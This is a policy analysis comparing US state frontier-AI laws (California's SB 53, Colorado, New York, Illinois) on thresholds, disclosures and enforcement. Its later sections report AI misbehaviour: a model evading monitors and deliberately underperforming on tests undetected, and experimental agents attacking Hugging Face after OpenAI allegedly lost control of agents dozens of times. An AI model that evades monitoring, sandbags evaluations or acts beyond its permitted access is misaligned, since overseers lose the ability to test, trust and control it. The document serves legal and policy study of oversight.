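The threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, months before lawmakers introduced SB 1047 or Colorado's bill. The order, in the Federal Register (2023), required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their training, security and test results. It defined these models mainly by capability. They were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave three examples:

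- making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, it applied the requirement to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, an interim threshold that has become the most copied number in American frontier law.

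SB 1047 adopted the order's number, as Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. It also repeated the order's technical description of a large computing cluster, including a networking speed of more than 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a close match is hard to explain except by copying. The bill's list of dangers also resembled the order's. An early version, summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, listed weapons capable of mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount from autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human. SB 53 combines these categories with the order's third example, evading control.

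The second test changed more than the first. SB 1047 applied only if the training run also cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than that and fallen outside the bill. SB 53 replaced the cost test with a revenue test, which determines how heavy a company's duties are.

Colorado's act belongs to another family of laws. Rice and colleagues trace it to a Connecticut bill, and compare its developers and deployers to privacy law's "processors", who handle personal data, and "controllers", who decide what happens to it. Governor Newsom used criteria from this second family when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected to the bill's focus on large models and complained that it ignored essentially the same things Colorado tests for: whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used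 sensitive data. SB 53's drafters were writing for the same governor and had Colorado's text available, but they did not adopt its tests. They kept the compute threshold and made the duties lighter.

SB 53 uses the 2023 order's threshold even though President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law. SB 53 omits a useful part of the order, a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. That lower threshold partly addressed the concern Newsom later raised about small, specialized models. SB 53 also requires a foundation model to be general in its output, which may exclude a specialized biology model of any size.

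### Regulating by capability or by company

Compute thresholds rest on the observation that larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. Under SB 53, the state should consider certain criteria when it reviews the act's definitions, including whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two, because a company has to plan a run large enough to be covered in advance, and measuring compute requires no judgment about what is dangerous. Verification is harder because the developer and its cloud provider hold the records.

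The weaknesses of computation as a measure have become more serious. According to the committee's analysis, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computation as training becomes more efficient. It also cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much computation by 2026 as models did in 2023. Together these trends mean that a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are no longer near the frontier, while dangerous models become possible below it. SB 53 also counts only computation used to train or modify a model, so the total does not change if a developer gets better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

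A law could test models directly for dangerous capabilities. This is the most principled approach, since capabilities are what make a model dangerous, and it would cover a small biology model as easily as a huge chatbot. The federal government has moved in this direction for cybersecurity with President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created a category of "covered frontier model" based on cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before its release to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

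The order also shows how difficult such a test is to write. It does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from within the classified process. Developers can discuss with the government whether a model is in scope, but the firm still sees practical difficulties. This uncertainty is tolerable in a voluntary program, but a state law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation needs a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before spending heavily on training. Capability tests mostly produce results after training, and those results depend on how much effort the testers put in.

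SB 53 avoids much of this problem by using compute and capability at different stages. A compute threshold determines which developers have to look for dangerous capabilities. Each large developer then has to define its own capability thresholds and explain what it will do when a model reaches them. The law still misses dangerous models below the compute threshold, but the legislature does not have to write a test for bioweapons knowledge into a statute.

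The other alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. Such a law would cover everything developed by any AI company above a certain size, measured by revenue or perhaps by research spending. Many of the precautions in a frontier law, such as security against theft, internal governance and whistleblower protection, already apply to the company as a whole rather than to each model separately. A company-based law would also cover unreleased models without a separate internal-use clause, and a leading developer could not escape it by training its models more efficiently.

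The main objection is that a company's size is a poor sign of danger. A large retailer with a modest AI team might meet a revenue test, while a small laboratory with a dangerous model would not. SB 53 reduces the first problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that meet its compute test, but it doesn't solve the second. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, trains a frontier model and uses it only internally. With no sales, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to publish a framework or send the state assessments. Because it has not deployed the model, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and respect the whistleblower protections, but the state might otherwise learn nothing about the model.

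A drafter could close this gap by measuring research spending as well as revenue, or by applying the internal-use duties to every frontier developer. Extending the duties is simpler, because it needs no new accounting definition and few companies can afford a frontier training run. A compute threshold combined with a company test is still the most workable option for a state law. But the company test should identify which companies can afford the duties, and revenue is a poor measure of that for a company funded mainly by investment.

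### Developers, deployers and people who modify models

Colorado divided duties according to who had the relevant information and control. The developer knew how it had trained the system, and the deployer knew whom the system affected and could offer them an appeal. Rice and colleagues explain that developers had fewer affirmative duties because they did not deal with consumers or ultimately control how anyone used the system.

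The same principle leads to a different result in frontier law. A bank that adds a frontier model to its customer service knows a lot about its customers but almost nothing about whether the model could help design a pathogen. The developer is in a much better position to find out, and only the developer can act before release, so SB 53 has no deployer role. If a drafter copied Colorado's developer and deployer roles, many of the duties would fall on companies that could do little to fulfill them, and an unreleased model would often have no deployer.

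Colorado's approach is more useful for the harder problem of people who modify someone else's model. Its act treated a company as a developer if it deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. An employer could become a developer by retraining a purchased hiring tool on its own past decisions. The act made an exception for changes that came from a system continuing to learn after release, if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation covered them.

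The frontier laws mostly use computation instead. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* draws the same contrast. SB 1047 explicitly treated a company that fine-tuned a covered model as a developer if it used at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It also required the original developer to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

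SB 53 dropped this rule, which left a gap. Suppose one company releases a foundation model trained with 9×10^25 operations, and another fine-tunes it with a further 2×10^25. The act counts the original training run together with later modifications, so the resulting model, at 1.1×10^26 operations, seems to be a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer.

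A court could fill the gap by counting the inherited computation toward the second company's total. But then a student who downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it for an afternoon would also inherit more than 10^26 operations and become a frontier developer. The literal reading is probably better, but it lets someone strip the safeguards from a downloaded frontier model at very little cost without acquiring any duties under SB 53.

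Colorado's test would cover that person if a drafter replaced "algorithmic discrimination" with "catastrophic risk", because the test depends on what a change does, not on how much computation it takes. But a small company may be unable to tell whether its changes have created such a risk. BSA's redline would have made a company that modifies a high-risk system responsible only for the risk it introduces and for information in its possession, custody or control. This limit is sensible, but the legislature did not write it into the 2024 act. A frontier law could apply a compute threshold to the original developer and a narrower, risk-based duty to anyone who knowingly removes a model's safeguards.

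## Writing the disclosure duties

A discrimination law and a frontier law can both require a company to publish a product's intended uses, its test results and the steps taken to manage its risks. Judging by its drafting history, though, SB 53 drew its disclosure duties mostly from documents that AI companies already published voluntarily and from the vetoed SB 1047, rather than from discrimination laws. Its duties also have a different purpose. They are supposed to show outsiders how a company looks for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them, whereas earlier disclosure laws inform a customer, or a person whom a system affects, about a particular use.

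### Three earlier disclosure laws

Colorado's 2024 act required developers to inform deployers, and deployers to inform consumers. The developer of a high-risk system had to give each deployer a statement describing the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, summarizing its training data, listing its known limitations, and explaining how the developer had tested it for algorithmic discrimination. The deployer needed this material for its impact assessment, which covered the system's purpose, the risk of discrimination, the data the system processed, its measured performance, and the plan for monitoring it.

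California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a generative AI system to post a "high-level summary" of the data sets used to train any system released since January 2022. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, counts 12 required categories of information, including who owns the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. LawAI, a legal research group, lists exemptions for systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense, and notes that the statute does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

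SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covers the outputs of generative AI systems. A company whose system has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio the system generates, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from its system.

Each of these disclosures helps a particular reader do something specific. An employer can decide whether a hiring tool suits its applicants, and someone looking at a suspicious photograph can check where it came from. The Open Markets Institute, which supports AB 2013, says summaries of training data can help people spot copyright problems and bias. But none of the three laws would reveal whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. AB 2013 comes closest, because a summary might mention virology papers, but a list of training data is poor evidence of a model's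 capabilities.

### SB 53's two documents

SB 53's transparency report covers a single model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in it. Only large developers need a frontier AI framework, which covers the whole company and must describe its approach to ten topics, from capability thresholds to internal governance.

The table compares the main items with their closest precedents. "Company practice" covers model cards, system cards, published safety frameworks and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. "New" marks items with no close equivalent in the three earlier laws or common company practice.

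| SB 53 item | Closest precedent | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Report:** contact details, release date, languages, types of output | Model cards | Company practice |
| **Report:** intended uses and restrictions on use | Colorado's statement of foreseeable and harmful uses; model cards | Similar to an earlier statute; also company practice |
| **Report:** catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | System cards; more distantly, Colorado's account of discrimination testing | Company practice |
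| **Report:** role of third-party evaluators | Seoul commitments | Company practice |
| **Framework:** use of national and international standards | Colorado's risk-management program, which relied on NIST and international standards | Similar to an earlier statute |
| **Framework:** capability thresholds, mitigations, review before deployment | Seoul commitments; company frameworks | Company practice |
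| **Framework:** security of unreleased model weights | Company frameworks; SB 1047 | Company practice |
| **Framework:** internal governance | Colorado's risk-management program; Seoul commitments | Similar to an earlier statute; also company practice |
| **Framework:** how the developer decides that a modification needs a new report | Colorado's act and AB 2013, which define the modification themselves | New, because the company sets the test |
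| **Framework:** response to critical safety incidents | SB 1047's incident duties | New |
| **Framework:** risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight | SB 1047's assessment before internal use | New |

### Evidence for where the duties came from

SB 53 itself contains strong evidence of company practice. In the act's findings, the California Legislature declared that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The act also lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as a system card or model card.

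Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents giving a model's intended uses, its test results and an address for questions. Several of SB 53's basic fields match that template. A system card is a longer version that frontier developers publish at launch, usually with safety tests. In *SB 53 (Wiener)*, its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection criticized these documents for varying so much in detail that some models may look safer than others when they are not. To address this, SB 53 sets a minimum list of contents.

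The framework also derives from SB 1047, which called its own required plan a "safety and security protocol." According to the committee, the bill used the same term until late amendments changed it to "frontier AI framework." The committee names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the report by Bommasani and colleagues as the bill's inspirations, but not Colorado's act or AB 2013.

Colorado's closest match is the item on intended uses. A common source explains this better than copying does. Colorado's act named model cards as one way for developers to deliver their documentation, so both states drew on the same industry document, just as both had used the OECD's definition of AI.

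There is slightly more evidence that SB 53 borrowed from AB 2013, but it is weak. SB 53's official digest opens by describing AB 2013's duty as existing law, and both laws require a developer to post something on its website whenever it releases a new or substantially modified system. But such digests routinely start with existing law, and a product's release is the obvious time to require information about it. SB 942 is in the chapter of California's Business and Professions Code immediately before SB 53's, yet the two laws have almost no disclosure duties in common.

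### Disclosure about the company

The committee explains the purpose of the transparency reports with a comparison from Bommasani and colleagues. Tobacco companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models' risks, so the law should make them share that knowledge before something goes wrong.

A frontier law that copied Colorado's documentation fields would require the wrong information. The "known limitations" field tells customers where a product performs badly, but a frontier regulator mostly wants to know about dangerous capabilities. Colorado's fields also describe a finished product, so they would not show what test result would make the company delay a release or who inside the company could order the delay. SB 53's framework is largely about those decisions.

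The change of purpose also removes a check on bad disclosures. A Colorado deployer could not have completed its impact assessment with useless documentation, so it had a reason to complain. Nobody needs a frontier developer's risk summary to do their own job in the same way, so SB 53 depends on researchers, journalists and watchdog groups to read these documents closely, and on the state to act on what they find.

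### Publication, updates and redaction

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. "Comply with" matters most because it turns a company's own policy into a legal duty. The company writes its own rules on topics the state sets. According to the committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

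This arrangement has an advantage because the companies have most of the technical expertise and can change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while letting government check the results. The report treats how detailed a framework needs to be as an open question.

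The disadvantage is that vague commitments are safer for the company. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise not to release a model that passes a certain test, but a promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring the framework to define thresholds, but the company still chooses how precise they are.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Colorado's act and AB 2013 required new information when the product changed, whereas SB 53 also requires it when the company's policy changes. This addition is useful because a company can raise the public's risk without altering a model, by weakening its rules for releasing it. But the 30 days apparently run from the change, so a company could relax a rule,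 release a model under the new version and explain the change weeks later. A drafter could close this gap by requiring publication before a weaker rule takes effect.

Earlier laws take two approaches to secrecy. Colorado's act did not require developers to disclose trade secrets or information that would create a security risk for them. AB 2013 has no such exception, which led xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to sue. According to Goodwin, xAI argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also makes a free-speech claim. American Bazaar reported that a federal judge refused in 2026 to halt the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The case is now on appeal. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued over Colorado's act in April 2026.

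SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public-safety ground has no real equivalent in a discrimination law, because the details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, while the results of a bias test pose no such danger.

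SB 53's redaction clause should make a property claim like xAI's harder to bring against it, but offers less protection against a free-speech claim. AB 2013 mostly requires disclosure of facts about data, while SB 53 requires companies to publish their own judgments about risk, which a court might treat as closer to compelled opinion.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. SB 53 requires the company to keep the unredacted information but gives the attorney general no express right to see it, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers. Restoring SB 1047's provision would be an easy improvement.

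### False statements made in good faith

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a good-faith statement that was reasonable under the circumstances. The committee lists this exception among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

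The exception requires the developer's belief to be both honest and reasonable. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon, and outside scientists later show that it can. If the developer had tested the model seriously, the exception would probably protect the developer. If it had run no tests, an honest belief would not be enough.

Some exception of this kind makes sense because tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable, and a company that risked a fine for every honest error would publish as little as possible. But a case may then depend on what the company knew when it made the statement, and the company holds most of that evidence.

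The exception covers only statements. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes it has followed its framework may avoid a penalty for saying so, but the act separately penalizes the failure to follow the framework. But the civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report faces no fine under the act.

### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

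In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, published an analysis accusing OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the allegations for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group cannot sue for penalties itself because SB 53 allows only the attorney general to do so.

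The accusation relies on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which the company identifies as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for every category except manipulation. In the loss-of-control category, for example, a Tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.

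According to Forlini, OpenAI gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no loss-of-control assessment. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argues that a company may choose its own rules but must then follow them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

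Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in each category, but OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". It does say it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. It also says that it documents its risk assessment results in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires, and that it publishes details in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. But it does not specify that those results will include a tier for each category.

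SB 53 makes much the same disclosure mandatory. It requires a large developer to summarize, in its transparency report, the risk assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. If reviewing the tiers is part of OpenAI's assessment, the outcome arguably belongs in the report. OpenAI could answer that a summary may convey the substance without the tier labels.

That answer works well for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework and says it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This is close to the framework's description of Tier 3. The answer works less well for loss of control. The card reports that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, that it can deliberately underperform on tests without detection,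 and that it is better aligned than its predecessor. These are serious disclosures, but because the card says "sometimes" rather than "reliably", a reader is left unsure whether OpenAI considers Astra a Tier 1 or a Tier 2 model.

OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its policy required. OpenAI answered that it needed the extra safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. SB 53's updating rule requires a published justification for a material change to a framework, but a company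 can avoid that duty by presenting a new reading of an unclear sentence as a clarification.

The state has since acted against OpenAI, though on other grounds. In late September 2026, the attorney general subpoenaed the company over a July incident in which its experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. The attorney general sued in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Those allegations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits, but the title page cites the state's general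 laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The lawsuit is therefore not an official answer to the Midas Project's argument about tiers.

The dispute does show that publication can work as intended, since an outside group found the discrepancy by comparing documents OpenAI had published. A frontier law could make a simple improvement to the text by requiring each transparency report to give a result for every threshold in the company's framework, or explain why the company did not assess it. OpenAI would then have had to publish a loss-of-control tier for Astra or explain why there was none.

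## Assigning enforcement

Enforcing a frontier law requires checking what developers publish and file for errors, and taking violators to court. These jobs take different skills. A drafter can leave both to the attorney general, bring in a regulator that already supervises another industry, or create a new body. California, New York and Illinois all rely on their attorneys general to enforce their frontier laws in court, and none lets private citizens sue for violations, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The states differ more in who checks developers' publications and filings.

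### Attorneys general and consumer-protection law

An attorney general's powers over companies come largely from consumer-protection law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. A court can then order the company to stop, make it return money to customers, and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Before suing, the attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses under the Government Code. The office has used these powers against misleading advertisers and can use them against AI companies without a new statute.

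Colorado's 2024 act made a violation an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which supplied subpoenas, court orders and penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It also let the attorney general write rules and require developers to hand over documentation within 90 days. The attorney general's office never used these powers, because lawmakers replaced the act before it took effect. But the office had to defend the act against xAI's lawsuit, which Simpson describes as a constitutional challenge.

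SB 53 invokes much less. The text in AGORA sets a civil penalty for a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited false statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

The frontier chapter gives the attorney general no subpoena power and no right to seek a court order, and it does not declare a violation to be unfair competition. The act mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower chapter, which lets an employee ask a court to stop retaliation. The frontier chapter's only rulemaking power lets the state's emergency-services office accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's.

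A clause near the end of SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general can probably treat a breach of SB 53 as unfair competition and use the wider powers of the Unfair Competition Law. This matters most for smaller frontier developers. SB 53's fines don't apply to them, but a court could order them to publish a missing transparency report. The Unfair Competition Law could also increase the penalty for a misleading statement, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person such a statement reached. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty.

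District attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53's rule that only the attorney general may recover its penalties could be narrower than it looks. These points are all open to argument in court, but a drafter could settle most of them in one sentence, as Colorado did, by also making a violation of the frontier law an unfair trade practice.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no penalty under a state frontier law is publicly known. Only one of the three laws, SB 53, is in force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face comes closest to a test, but its title page cites only older, general laws.

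In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of experimental agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance, which means removing a danger to the public. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither, which is a good reason for the state to prefer the older laws.

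Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument is also an old one. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he said the law is the same for "a car or a toy", and that nobody may build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

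The complaint also shows the limits of a subpoena. In it, the state accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the state's account is right, a subpoena is much less useful to an office that does not already know which records exist.

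Other enforcers have used general law in similar ways. Florida, which has no frontier law, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, over the safety of ChatGPT. Its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports in the fall that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers.

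Bonta's office obtained safety concessions from OpenAI before SB 53 took effect, because OpenAI began as a charity and the attorney general oversees charitable assets. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" over the company's restructuring. The office says it secured commitments that OpenAI would prioritize safety and stay in California. Few other frontier developers began as charities, so drafters cannot rely on this power.

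### New York's Department of Financial Services

The original RAISE Act assigned oversight to New York's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The March 2026 amendments moved it to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Cooley explains that from January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with this office. The statement identifies the developer, its New York addresses, certain beneficial owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years.

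New York's system is closer to registration than to licensing, because the office does not approve the model. The office will publish a list of the companies covered, which solves a problem that SB 53 leaves open. SB 53 does not require developers to register, so California officials have to work out for themselves which companies it covers.

Developers must also pay an assessment toward the office's operating costs. Financial regulators are commonly funded this way, which makes them less dependent on the state's annual budget. Unusually, though, so few companies qualify under frontier law that each will pay a noticeable share of its regulator's costs, and the loss of one would raise the bill for the rest.

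New York's most valuable gain is probably the office's broad rulemaking power, which includes considering additional reporting or publication requirements. If transparency reports omit results for some of a company's own risk thresholds, the office could try to fix this with a rule, while California would need another bill. But an agency can't make rules that contradict its statute. In March, lawmakers removed the original RAISE Act's ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the office presumably cannot restore it by rule.

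DFS already oversees cybersecurity at financial companies and takes their reports of cyber incidents. That experience should help it assess how a developer protects its model weights from theft, but it is much less useful for judging whether a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. New York gave DFS more power to ask questions, but the amendments also deleted the RAISE Act's own whistleblower protections, which covered contractors as well as employees. This makes it riskier for insiders to suggest what DFS should ask.

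### The board proposed in SB 1047

California came close to creating a specialist body. SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency but independent of the Department of Technology, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board and the agency would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, adopted regulations to update which models the bill covered, and set standards for auditors. The attorney general would still have brought the lawsuits, with express power to seek injunctions, damages and attorney's fees.

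A legislature can choose the members of a new body for their technical knowledge, but the body starts without investigators, a record of cases or settled procedures, and may take years to acquire them. The board never met, so its usefulness is hard to judge.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53 also dropped audits, and with them the standards for auditors. It gives no agency the job of issuing guidance on what a good framework contains. This may be the most serious omission, since the law lets companies write their own frameworks.

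A board of this kind would work better alongside an attorney general than in place of one, and SB 1047 used it that way. The board's weakness was its lack of staff to investigate between meetings. New York's office may prove a more practical version of the same idea if DFS hires people who understand the models.

### Penalties in the three state laws

The three states started from quite different bills but ended up with similar penalties.

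| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Maximum in an earlier version | $10 million | $10 million, then $30 million | Not compared here |
| Annual independent audit | None; lawmakers removed it from the bill | None; lawmakers removed it in 2026 | From 2028 |

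SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million during drafting, according to the committee. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the computing cost of training the model for a first offense and 30% for a repeat offense. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million. New York's original law used the same two dollar amounts.

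SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model two weeks early could treat the fine as a business expense. Penalties can add up across several violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count a failure that continues for months. SB 942, California's law on tracing AI-generated content, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation (Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4). At that rate, penalties for a missing document would reach $1 million after 200 days. A frontier law could reuse the daily rule with a larger amount.

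In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency enforces the registration duty by imposing penalties after a hearing. According to Morrison Foerster, a developer that operates without a disclosure statement, files false information in one or fails to pay its assessment can owe $1,000 a day on top of any unpaid assessment.

Business groups still thought SB 53's penalties were too harsh. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The objection to the fine is weak because $1 million is the maximum and the act ties the amount to the severity of the violation. A correction period is reasonable for a missing contact address, but it makes little sense for a company that has released a model in breach of its own framework,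 because the public may be using the model throughout those 60 days.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois addresses the shortage of expertise by requiring large frontier developers to pay for annual independent audits from January 2028. The audits check whether developers comply with the act's framework requirements. Auditors must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The signed report must describe any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

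The idea is sensible because an attorney general who receives such a report can start from a specialist's list of problems. California's drafters had a similar plan, with audits from 2030, but dropped it along with other provisions that opponents disliked. MultiState notes that Illinois's later start date gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure the audits will need. The most obvious practical objection is that the law requires annual audits from a profession that barely exists. If only a handful of firms qualify, they will also depend on a handful of clients, which makes independence harder to maintain even with the rule on financial interests.

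The audit's scope is a more serious weakness. Vague promises are easy to keep, so a company that makes them could pass its audit while one that makes more ambitious promises fails. Illinois also requires the developer to send the state only a redacted copy of the report, so the attorney general may have to go to court to get the most important evidence, even if the auditor has already seen it.

An auditor who discovers that a developer is hiding something may also lack whistleblower protection. Illinois protects the developer's employees who work on critical safety incidents, but apparently not the staff of an outside firm. California removed contractors from its protections, which the Assembly committee says leaves auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected. A drafter copying the Illinois audit should extend the protections to auditors and let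 the attorney general read the full report in confidence.

### Judging a catastrophic-risk assessment

Attorneys general have far more experience with harms that have already happened. In February 2026, for example, Bonta's office was investigating xAI over nonconsensual sexual images from its Grok chatbot while he was building an AI oversight program, according to The Criterion AI, a blog that cites a Reuters interview. In such a case, the images exist and the victims can testify, so nobody needs to estimate whether harm might occur.

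Experience with hiring tools would not help an investigator much in judging tests of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. Discrimination cases can require statistics, but the basic comparison is familiar. If a hiring tool selects 30% of male applicants and 15% of equally qualified female applicants, an investigator can show a court the difference. Suppose instead that a developer reports that volunteers who used its model did no better at planning a biological attack than volunteers who used a search engine. To judge that result, an investigator has to know whether the volunteers had enough skill and time, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards, and whether the model was performing as well as it could. The last question matters because GPT-6 Astra is able to underperform without being detected.

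The current frontier laws mostly avoid the problem because they require little judgment from an enforcer. An office needs no knowledge of biology to see that a company published no framework. If a company promised in its framework to get an outside test before release and then skipped it, the case resembles an ordinary one about a broken promise to consumers. California's complaint against OpenAI is similar. It compares the company's assurances about monitoring and containment with what the agents did, and the attack itself provided the evidence of danger.

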